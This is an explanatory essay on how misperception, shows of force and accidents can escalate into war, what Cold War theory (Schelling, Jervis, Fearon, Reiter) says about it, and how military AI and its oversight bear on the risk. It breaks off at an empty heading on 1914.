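# Misunderstanding, Shows of Force and Accidental Escalation, and What Oversight of Military AI Can Do

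## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

States in a dispute use their armed forces against each other long before they fight. They send patrols close to a rival's coast or airspace, intercept its ships and aircraft, put their own forces on alert, and stage exercises near the border. They usually do this to make the other side hold back. But it brings armed people, and increasingly armed machines, close together, and the other government has to guess what the moves mean. Cold War strategists worried a great deal that such a dispute could grow into a war that neither government chose, and the use of artificial intelligence in armed forces has revived that worry.

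The argument that many people now make about military AI is a chain of four claims:

1. Rival states try to hold each other back by moves short of attack.
2. Each side misreads some of the other's moves.
3. Misreading makes accidents more likely, and makes it more likely that an accident spreads into fighting or a wider war.
4. Weakly overseen AI makes this worse, and better oversight would reduce the danger.

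The argument comes from several sources. Chinese interceptions in the South China Sea have led analysts to fear that accidents and misperceptions will raise tensions until governments lose control, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank in Washington. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes a version of this claim about AI. It warns that weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions could cause unanticipated escalation, perform unreliably in unfamiliar settings and erode human oversight. AI that only informs people can cause trouble too. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the US military made plans in spring 2026 to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report produced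 with AI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarised a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review found that Chinese military researchers fear American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. This fear fits the chain badly because it concerns AI that works well. Better testing would make such a system better at finding missiles, so it would not ease the fear. The last claim therefore contains two claims, that AI adds to the danger and that oversight removes it, and someone could accept the first but doubt the second.

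The rest of the chain has critics too. CNAS disputed the fear it had described, because truly inadvertent wars are rare and few conflicts in history have begun without policymakers' authorisation. The US government has made nearly the opposite claim about AI, in a fact sheet quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It said that AI could give decision-makers better information sooner and so help them avoid unintended escalation. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) held in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nobody can yet settle the matter empirically, at least for nuclear forces, because states have barely begun to build AI into them.

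### Two meanings of "mutual restraint"

"Mutual restraint" would be a natural name for what rivals do to each other in the first claim, but it is ambiguous, because "restraint" can mean holding a rival back or holding oneself back. A restraint manoeuvre is any move short of attack that a state makes to hold a rival back, such as a patrol, interception, alert or show of force. Self-restraint means using no force, or less than one could.

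In policy writing, restraint mostly means self-restraint. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends that the United States commit to "restraint" in some offensive operations that use AI or target a rival's AI systems, and it plainly wants fewer of them. Even the Second World War had such limits. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of escalation for the US Air Force, points out that most of the belligerents usually respected neutral territory, spared some types of target and left certain weapons unused.

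Two coastguards that shadow each other daily for years without firing are practising both kinds of restraint at once. Advising them to "increase mutual restraint" would be dangerously ambiguous, because one reader would send more boats and another would withdraw some.

Scholars usually speak of deterrence, signalling and coercion instead. RAND describes deterrence as convincing an adversary that it will be worse off if it takes an action than if it does not. A state can do this by threatening punishment, making success look unlikely, or offering rewards for leaving things as they are. Signalling means using words or actions to show a rival what a state wants or is prepared to do. Coercion is broader and means using threats or limited force to change a rival's behaviour. Most restraint manoeuvres are signals meant to deter, and they work only if the other side reads them roughly as the sender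 intended. That is hard to achieve when a patrol that one government orders for its own safety makes its neighbour feel less safe, a problem scholars call the security dilemma.

### Three ways a conflict can grow

RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Destruction alone does not determine whether an attack crosses such a threshold. The first great firebombing raid on Tokyo, in March 1945, caused more death and damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet leaders in both Japan and the United States saw Hiroshima as the beginning of a new phase of the war. Because thresholds depend on perception, one government may not notice a threshold that another considers obvious.

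Cold War writers often pictured escalation as a ladder. The strategist Herman Kahn's version had 44 rungs; a simpler one starts with normal peacetime, goes up to shows of force, and ends with all-out nuclear war. Restraint manoeuvres are already on this simpler ladder, one step up from the bottom. In its study, RAND objects that people don't climb ladders by accident, whereas states do escalate without meaning to. It prefers the image of climbers on a treacherous slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

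The literature distinguishes three kinds of escalation. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) uses the same three.

Deliberate escalation happens because a state wants it. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British war economy, knowing that it was crossing a line. (The decision also drew in the United States far sooner than Berlin had expected, so "deliberate" does not mean that the results go to plan.)

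Inadvertent escalation happens when a state does what it intended but crosses a line it did not foresee. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to hit an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took their first use as a major escalation of the war.

Accidental escalation starts with a mistaken or unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by accident. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

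The London case also shows how the kinds mix. The first bombs fell by mistake, but governments ordered everything that followed. This matters for the CNAS objection because a war can be authorised at every step and still result partly from an accident, if leaders were responding to that accident. Counting only wars that nobody authorised will therefore miss some of the cases the argument is about. RAND mentions a related hybrid, in which a state deliberately escalates because of a false report that the enemy has attacked.

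Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, in which a government crosses a line it does not see. That government needs information about how its rival thinks. Accidents mostly begin at the front line, and the remedies are reliable equipment, clear orders, sensible rules for the use of force and competent crews. Remedies for one kind can also make another more likely. RAND warns that measures to deter an enemy may raise the chance of accidents, while measures to reassure one may signal a reluctance to fight and so invite deliberate escalation.

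### What counts as military AI, and as oversight

Military AI covers "not only weapons but also decision support systems", according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service. A decision-support system informs or advises people but does not act itself. A prominent example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

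An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is common but not settled. Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. Weapons that seem to qualify are already in use. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two cases from Ukraine in the summer of 2026. In one, a Ukrainian developer reported that ten drones without a communications link had used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. In the other, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The wreck had a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent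 (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal Pentagon memo had set near-term deadlines for it.

Warning and command systems watch for an attack and carry alarms and orders. AI might recognise a missile launch faster than older software does, but there is no large collection of data on real nuclear attacks, so, as Horowitz notes, engineers would have to train it on simulated ones. AI used elsewhere in the armed forces can also affect nuclear weapons, because nuclear and conventional forces share some equipment. The United States, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that serves both purposes. The attacker may intend only a conventional war, but the victim may respond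 as though its nuclear deterrent were the target.

CSET describes how AI failures could contribute to each kind of escalation. A military that uses AI in an attack, or tampers with an enemy's AI, may cause unforeseen failures that lead to accidental escalation. A poorly trained or insecure system may give bad information to leaders, who then escalate without realizing it. A government that discovers one of its AI systems has been compromised may begin to doubt that its most important weapons work or would survive, and if war looks close, it may decide to strike while it can. Analysts constructed these scenarios, so they show that AI failures could lead to escalation in these ways but give little indication of how often that would happen.

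Oversight covers testing, limits on what a system may do, human review of its output and scrutiny from outside the organisation that uses it. As an example of such limits, CSET would give AI narrow questions that suit it and leave others to human judgement, including the interpretation of an adversary's intent, which is where misperception arises. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and about sixty countries have endorsed, calls for accountability within "a responsible human chain of command and control", but it is not legally binding.

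An audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, gives an example of weak oversight. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office questioned ten officials about ten AI projects at the Pentagon. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage monitoring AI after deployment, but three of the ten officials did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but this is still a basic gap in oversight.

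### Counting the risk

The claims are easier to keep apart with a little arithmetic:

*expected escalations per year = risky encounters per year × chance of an accident in each × chance that an accident escalates*

An encounter is any occasion when rival forces come close enough for something to go wrong. "Accident" here includes collisions, shots fired without orders, and serious misreadings, such as a radar crew mistaking a routine flight for an attack run.

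The numbers below are invented, and only the way they combine matters. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 risky encounters a year, 1 in 10,000 encounters produces an accident, and 1 accident in 50 escalates. They can expect 0.1 accidents and 0.002 escalations a year, or one escalation every 500 years on average. Now suppose cheap drones multiply the encounters by ten, and faster decisions double the chance that an accident escalates.

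| Invented case | Encounters per year | Chance of an accident | Chance it escalates | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 500 years |
| Ten times the encounters | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 50 years |
| Accidents also spread twice as often | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25 | 25 years |
| Oversight then halves the accidents | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 25 | 50 years |

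The average wait falls from 500 years to 25, even though no single encounter has become more likely to escalate by accident. An engineer who tested each drone would find it as safe as the crewed aircraft it replaced. An escalation could also come well before the average wait has passed. If escalations occur independently at a steady rate, an average of one every 25 years gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one in any given decade, compared with about 2 per cent at one every 500 years.

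Misperception enters the calculation twice. A pilot who misreads a manoeuvre may cause an accident, and a government that mistakes the accident for an ordered attack may turn it into a war. AI could raise or lower any of the three factors. For example, a system that identifies aircraft more accurately than a tired radar crew would lower the chance of an accident. A country's own testing and human review also mainly affect that chance, while a hotline between capitals mainly affects whether an accident spreads.

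These factors are hard to estimate, especially the last one. Most accidents happen in quiet times, when both governments have strong reasons to let the matter drop, so even a hundred harmless collisions are poor evidence about what would follow one during a crisis. The sum also leaves out deliberate attack. Two rivals could bring their expected accidents close to zero by ending all patrols, but if the patrols were deterring one of them, ending them would make a deliberate attack more likely.

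## How can two states that both want to avoid war be drawn into one?

Accidents are most dangerous between governments that already expect an attack. During the Cold War, economists and political scientists identified several ways two governments can come to expect an attack even though neither wants a war. In some, a government misreads its rival. Others can happen even when both governments understand each other's wishes perfectly, so better information alone would not prevent them.

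### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that somebody else will. Voicing that suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt the hunter who voiced it.

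Unlike the hunters, states also face the security dilemma, in which measures that protect one state can threaten another. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. The British found this hard to see. Their foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

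Jervis described two linked failures of empathy that make the dilemma worse. A government that knows its own forces are defensive assumes its rival knows this too, so it concludes that a rival who arms in response must be planning aggression. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way before the Senate in 1949, when he said that any nation claiming the new NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Even if the Soviet government was only frightened, it could not have convinced someone who reasoned this way that it was innocent.

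The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, or when governments believe it is. In 1914 generals on both sides thought that whichever army moved first could push deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation. Admirals expected no such advantage, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected the enemy's ports, so each navy prepared to defend itself. Only the armies had a reason to hurry, although the governments were as suspicious of each other at sea as on land. The generals were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage. Jervis argued that if both sides had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

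### When does it pay to strike first?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling had introduced the problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

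In this invented example, two states, A and B, must each decide whether to wait or strike without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are losses compared with peace.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B −4 |
| **A strikes** | A −4, B −10 | A −7, B −7 |

Both states like peace best, because the attacker loses 4 even in a perfectly successful surprise attack. But a state that expects to be attacked has reason to attack, since it would then lose 7 instead of 10.

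Let *p* be the chance, in A's judgement, that B will strike. A's average result is then:

- if A waits: −10*p*
- if A strikes: −7*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = −4 − 3*p*

Striking is better when 7*p* is greater than 4, so when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Schelling's rule gives the same answer by comparing two mistakes. Attacking a rival that would have waited leaves A worse off by 4. Waiting for a rival that attacks leaves A worse off by 3, because it loses 10 instead of 7. The threshold is the loss from the mistaken attack divided by the sum of the two losses, 4/(4 + 3).

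Now suppose a new weapon for surprise attacks reduces a lone first striker's loss to 2. The threshold falls to 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent. Both governments still prefer peace, but a level of suspicion they could tolerate before, say 50 per cent, is now enough to start a war.

This is what crisis stability means in practice. A crisis is stable if each side's fear of attack stays well below the level at which striking first would pay. Fear may rise, or the threshold may fall, and several changes can move the threshold:

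| Invented case | Cost of a mistaken attack | Cost of mistaken waiting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| A lone first striker loses only 2 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| The victim of a surprise attack loses 13 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| The victim of a surprise attack loses only 8 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Every loss doubles | 8 | 6 | 57% |

The last row shows that doubling the harm of war does not make a frightened state less likely to strike, because it doubles the harm from waiting too long as well as the harm from striking.

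A greedy state is different. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence, includes a short model of a nuclear power that is safe if it waits but could win something by attacking. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is a fixed cost. If *D* is 100 and we ignore *I*, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize worth more than 100. With a one-in-ten chance it needs a prize worth more than 900. Doubling the damage doubles the required prize, so a more terrible war does deter greed.

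Weapons that can survive a surprise attack make a greedy state's strike less likely to succeed and give a frightened state less reason to hurry. Jervis recalled that some American analysts argued around 1960, for this reason, that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Schelling pointed out that worrying about surprise attack may also reverse the usual answer on how many missiles a disarmament agreement should allow, since what matters is how many would survive an enemy's first strike.

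The threshold can also move during a war. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), Barry Posen argued that ordinary land, sea or air operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons even when nobody has made a mistake or wants a nuclear war. Suppose a navy hunts enemy submarines to protect its supply ships, and sinks some that carry nuclear missiles. The navy sees a conventional campaign going well, while the enemy sees its ability to retaliate shrinking day by day, which is the change in the third row of the table. Posen had already warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), an article about NATO's northern flank, that leaders on both sides would have to recognise such pressures to guard against them.

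New technology may add to the problem. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* points to non-nuclear technologies, particularly American ones, that threaten or seem to threaten a rival's nuclear forces. The fear among Chinese military researchers that American AI could find their missiles is one example. In a crisis, Beijing's beliefs about what the AI can do matter more than its actual abilities.

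### How fear grows

Manoeuvres meant to restrain another state can change how much that state fears an attack. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is preparing an attack, and B then puts its forces on alert. Suppose also that a state planning an attack would raise its alert in nine cases out of ten, and a peaceful but worried state in three out of ten. Out of 100 such situations, A should expect 18 alerts from attackers and 24 from worried states. After seeing the alert, A should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that B is preparing an attack from 20 per cent to 18 in 42, or about 43 per cent.

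With the original payoffs, A would still wait. With the payoffs that make striking first less damaging to A, it would attack, even though B raised the alert only to deter an attack. A's reasoning is reasonable, because states that plan to attack are more likely to raise the alert, and A cannot tell which kind of state it is facing.

Calling off the alert may not help much, because an attacker who wants surprise also has a reason to look relaxed. If a peaceful state would stand its forces down 50 per cent of the time and an attacker would do so 40 per cent of the time as a cover, A's estimate of the chance of an attack only falls from 20 per cent to 17. A gesture is more reassuring when an aggressor would be less likely to make it.

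In Schelling's model, the two sides' fears do not build up step by step as each worries about the other's worry, though he had tried to prove that they multiply without limit. He gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or error, and asked what two rational governments would do. Both choose to wait or both choose to strike, and they never make each other only slightly more likely to attack. In the example above, if both know that the chance of a mistaken attack by either side is 50 per cent, both still wait. If the chance for B is 60 per cent, A strikes in self-defence, B foresees this and strikes too, and war is certain.

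Two governments' fear of each other compounds if nervousness or imperfect machinery influences their decisions. Schelling's example was a warning system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given amount of money, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that feels in greater danger will accept weaker evidence of an attack, so it becomes more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. This puts its rival in greater danger, and the rival starts accepting weaker evidence too.

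How much the risk of a mistaken attack grows depends on how strongly each side reacts to the risk from the other. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake starts at 10 per cent, then rises by some fraction of the other side's chance. If the fraction is a half, both chances settle at 20 per cent. If it is eight tenths, they settle at 50 per cent, and at nine tenths they reach 100 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two pairs of rivals with nearly the same habits could face very different risks.

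Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand stronger evidence before acting, but Schelling noted that neither can check whether the other is doing so. An inspector can look at a radar station but can't see how much certainty its owner will require before ordering an attack. He suggested that the richer side might benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system. It might even gain by visibly giving up some of its own ability to attack by surprise, because a less fearful rival would have less reason to strike.

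### Raising the risk on purpose

Schelling also explained why a government might want some risk of a war that neither side intends. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal, but a threat to do something that might get out of hand is more credible. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip us both into the water", the other probably won't believe it, but rocking the boat is more persuasive.

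A threat can work even if it creates only a small risk of war. Suppose a state would gain 1 by ignoring the threat but lose 19 if war followed. With a 5 per cent chance of war, its average result is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19, which is zero. At any higher risk, the state would lose on average by ignoring the threat. A small risk is also better for the side making the threat, because that side faces the same danger until the other has had time to understand and back down.

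Schelling called this brinkmanship, by which he meant deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one doesn't fully control. He pictured the brink as a slope, much as RAND pictures escalation, where nobody knows exactly how likely the next step is to cause a fall. Many restraint manoeuvres make sense as brinkmanship. Schelling thought the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky. A crisis that ends well doesn't show that the risk was small, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette, he observed, gives someone little reason to think it safe.

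Brinkmanship complicates the claim that better oversight would make everyone safer. A government that relies on it benefits when rivals believe that its forces might do something it did not order. If it could prove that its ships, missiles and software would never misfire, it would lose part of that threat. Few governments would admit to thinking this way, and most would surely prefer to avoid accidents with their own weapons, but their interest in preventing all accidents is weaker than it appears.

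### Why don't they just talk?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that most such explanations don't show why states fail to reach a settlement they both prefer to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so such a settlement should nearly always exist. He illustrated this with two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both.

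Two states that both want to avoid war can fail to reach a settlement because each knows things the other does not, such as how strong it is or how much it cares about the dispute, and has a reason to lie about them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan. The Japanese, who had much better intelligence, were less certain of the outcome, and their chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have compromised. But they would not have believed a Japanese boast, and Japan could not explain how it meant to win without spoiling its plan.

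Honest warnings fail for the same reason. In July 1914 Russia told Germany it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because Berlin expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant it. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Since any government can claim that it is willing to fight, governments turn to signals that a bluffer would hesitate to send. Fearon listed building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Some of these are persuasive because they are dangerous. A state that is unwilling to fight won't want to send its troops to the border, so sending them shows resolve, but it also brings war closer. On this account, a risky manoeuvre may be two governments'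 attempt to clear up a misunderstanding rather than the result of one.

The other obstacle is that neither side may be able to trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon showed how an advantage to attacking first makes this worse. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is now worth $40, so each side must get more than $40 to leave the other alone. The range of workable splits shrinks from $30–$70 to $40–$60. If whoever attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, the range disappears.

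Fearon doubted that fear of surprise attack would often cause a war by itself. He argued that if both sides prefer peace and worry only about each other's fear, they should be able to resolve this by talking. He cited the political scientist Robert Powell, who concluded that fully rational adversaries would not fall into the spiral of fear that Schelling described. He also noted that the governments of 1914 had the same military technology before July of that year and were at peace.

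The payoff table suggests why talking might not prevent war. Suppose B has secretly decided to strike. It will lose 4 if A waits and 7 if A strikes, so it wants A to wait and will promise peace. A peaceful B would make the same promise, so A learns nothing from it. Still, Fearon's point about 1914 is strong. First-strike advantages can exist for years without causing a war, and they seem to need some other quarrel before they become dangerous. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, leaves out this long period of peace in one scenario, which opens with credible evidence that the enemy may launch within hours.

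Two states can have a quarrel and keep secrets from each other without going to war. *War Is in the Error Term* accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, we can use theory to identify dangerous situations, but not to predict which crisis will end in war.

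### Should a worried state be firm or reassuring?

Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict in which each side's hostile acts provoke more from the other. In the spiral model, a government punishes or threatens its rival, believing this will make it behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the first government decides that it was too mild and threatens harder. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The model's remedy is conciliation, though theories conflict on how to deal with a hostile neighbour.

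In the deterrence model, concessions lead to war. A government makes concessions to calm its rival, but the rival concludes that threats work and makes new demands. When the government finally decides to stand firm, the rival no longer believes its warnings, goes too far and starts a war. The remedy in this model is firmness from the beginning. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* points out that war results from misperception in both models, but the misperceptions are opposite. A government wrongly expects threats to work in a spiral, whereas in the deterrence model it wrongly expects concessions to work, and its rival then wrongly expects more of them.

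An extra patrol might prevent a war with a greedy neighbour but help to cause one with a frightened neighbour. A state that knows about the security dilemma can still choose the wrong policy. Jervis observed that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the existing order.

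According to the handout, firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state will take any concession for weakness. Concessions are riskier if the rival is strong, if its claims are illegitimate, or if what it gains would help it take more. But some aggressors sincerely think they are the injured party, and firmness may provoke them. The advice depends mostly on the rival's intentions and how it sees itself, which are the things governments find hardest to know. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, adds that governments misjudge military strength, and that they misjudge third states as well as the enemy. A government could read its rival's intentions correctly and still blunder into war because it overrated its own army.

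Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, proposed that a peaceful state can show a rival what it is like by making a gesture that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating. Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain this with a model in which two states meet twice, first over something small and then over something big. In the second round, a peaceful state gets a payoff of 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it takes advantage of a cooperative rival, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it alone does. An aggressive state's top two payoffs are swapped, so it would rather take advantage of a cooperative rival than cooperate.

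Suppose each state thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other is peaceful, and let *s* be how much the first meeting matters compared with the second. An aggressor can expect a payoff of 0.4*s* from cheating at once and 0.4 − 0.6*s* from pretending to be peaceful and cheating later, so it will cheat at once if *s* is above 0.4. A peaceful state can expect 0.4 − 0.4*s* from cooperating and 0.2*s* from holding back, so it will cooperate if *s* is below about 0.67. Between those two values, only peaceful states cooperate, so each side learns whether the other is peaceful. Neither side learns this outside that range, because aggressors pretend to be peaceful when *s* is below 0.4 and peaceful states are too frightened to cooperate when it is above about 0.67.

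Kydd's result is encouraging because such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other, but the range narrows as trust falls. If the chance that the rival is peaceful is 10 per cent instead of 20, the first meeting has to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second. Governments that can't estimate these values could easily miss the range.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As predicted, peaceful players were best at recognising each other when the first round was moderately important. But the effect was much smaller than in theory. Players remained quite unsure of each other even after the most convincing signals, and pairs of peaceful players often failed to cooperate. Low trust at the start also made cooperation considerably harder, although in the model a smaller first step makes up for it.

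## Have misunderstandings or accidents actually started wars?

States have nearly always waited when in the position of Schelling's householder and burglar, who may each shoot for fear that the other is about to. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for pre-emptive wars among the 67 wars fought between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as pre-emptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected its enemy to attack soon. He wrote that the essence of pre-emption is that it is "motivated by fear, not by greed" (quoted in E-International Relations). He found three such wars: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967. He thought the attackers had other important motives even in these three.

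Some scholars would shorten the list. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war in a century. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, doubts even that case. He argues that it did not meet all of his conditions for a pre-emptive war: an acute crisis with both armies on high alert, offensive weapons on both sides that a first strike could destroy, and roughly equal ability to attack. Israeli aircraft destroyed about 80 per cent of the Egyptian, Syrian and Jordanian warplanes on the ground, and the victory was so easy that some historians think Israel's leaders saw an opportunity and were not especially afraid.

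Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 29 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive, a much higher figure than Reiter's. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to have to fight eventually and would rather do so before its rival grows stronger. Lindley counted any attack by a state content with the existing order on one that wanted to change it. His databases did not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate the two kinds of war. Preventive wars probably account for most of the difference between the two figures.

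Reiter argued that pre-emption is rare because a state that attacks first looks like the aggressor to its allies and its own public, which damages it politically. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, adds that governments are seldom sure what a rival's mobilisation means. In Schelling's models uncertainty increases fear, but in practice it often seems to give leaders a reason to wait.

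### The case against accidental war

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the introduction to a book about the Cold War, Reiter (2025) extended his argument from pre-emption to unwanted escalation in general. He holds that crises since 1945 have almost never grown into wars that neither side chose. He also argues that governments don't practise the brinkmanship Schelling described, because they hate to give up the power to stay out of a war. He thinks that when they move forces forward in a crisis, they are usually just preparing in case they have to fight. In his chapter *Brinkmanship* (2025), he allows for a few cases of unwanted escalation, but says that no state caused them by creating risk on purpose.

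Reiter examined two collections of attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states and found only one partial example of a government conceding because it feared losing control, the Cuban missile crisis. This is evidence against the view that crises are very dangerous but one side usually gives way before anything goes wrong.

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) also applies the argument to recent fighting. He points out that India and Pakistan stopped well short of all-out war in 2025, and that Iran answered American bombing that summer by attacking a base it knew had missile defences. The United States was at war with Iran the following year. That war was plainly deliberate, so it doesn't contradict Reiter, but it suggests that a well-controlled crisis may only postpone a war.

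The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar view from diplomatic documents. According to the historian Hal Brands, Trachtenberg has shown that two countries tend to avoid war when neither really wants it. On this view, leaders usually notice when a crisis is becoming dangerous and can pull back. If they see the danger and press on, they have accepted a risk of war, so a war that follows should not be called an accident.

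Brands gives the example of 1967, when Egyptian leaders moved their army into the Sinai peninsula and blockaded an Israeli port, knowing the danger. But the crisis had begun in May of that year, when the Soviet government falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria to check and found no sign of them, but the Egyptian build-up continued.

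This dispute matters for policy. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, argue that if Washington holds back for fear of provoking Beijing into a war over Taiwan, China's leader, Xi Jinping, may become more optimistic about what China would gain and lose in a war. They open with the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote that no wars are accidental, but that governments often don't intend a war's length, its bloodiness or their own defeat.

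Blainey's remark leaves a lot of room for misperception. A government may start a war on purpose because it has misread its rival and wrongly expects to win quickly. Lindley and a colleague found that states that started wars won 73 per cent of them in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent after 1945, and Lindley takes this as a sign of growing miscalculation. This is weak evidence, because a government can understand a gamble and still lose it, as Japan might have done in 1904. But it's hard to believe that so many governments knew they would probably fail.

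The Korean War may be the best example since 1945 of a misreading that led to a much larger war. In early October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Officials in Washington thought this was a bluff, and Beijing did not believe their assurances that they had no designs on China. Mao had at first opposed North Korea's attack on the South for fear of the consequences, as the political scientist Graham Allison notes, but within weeks of Zhou's warning Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other. This was inadvertent escalation unless, as some historians think, Mao would have intervened whatever the Americans did.

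### Did Europe stumble into war in 1914?

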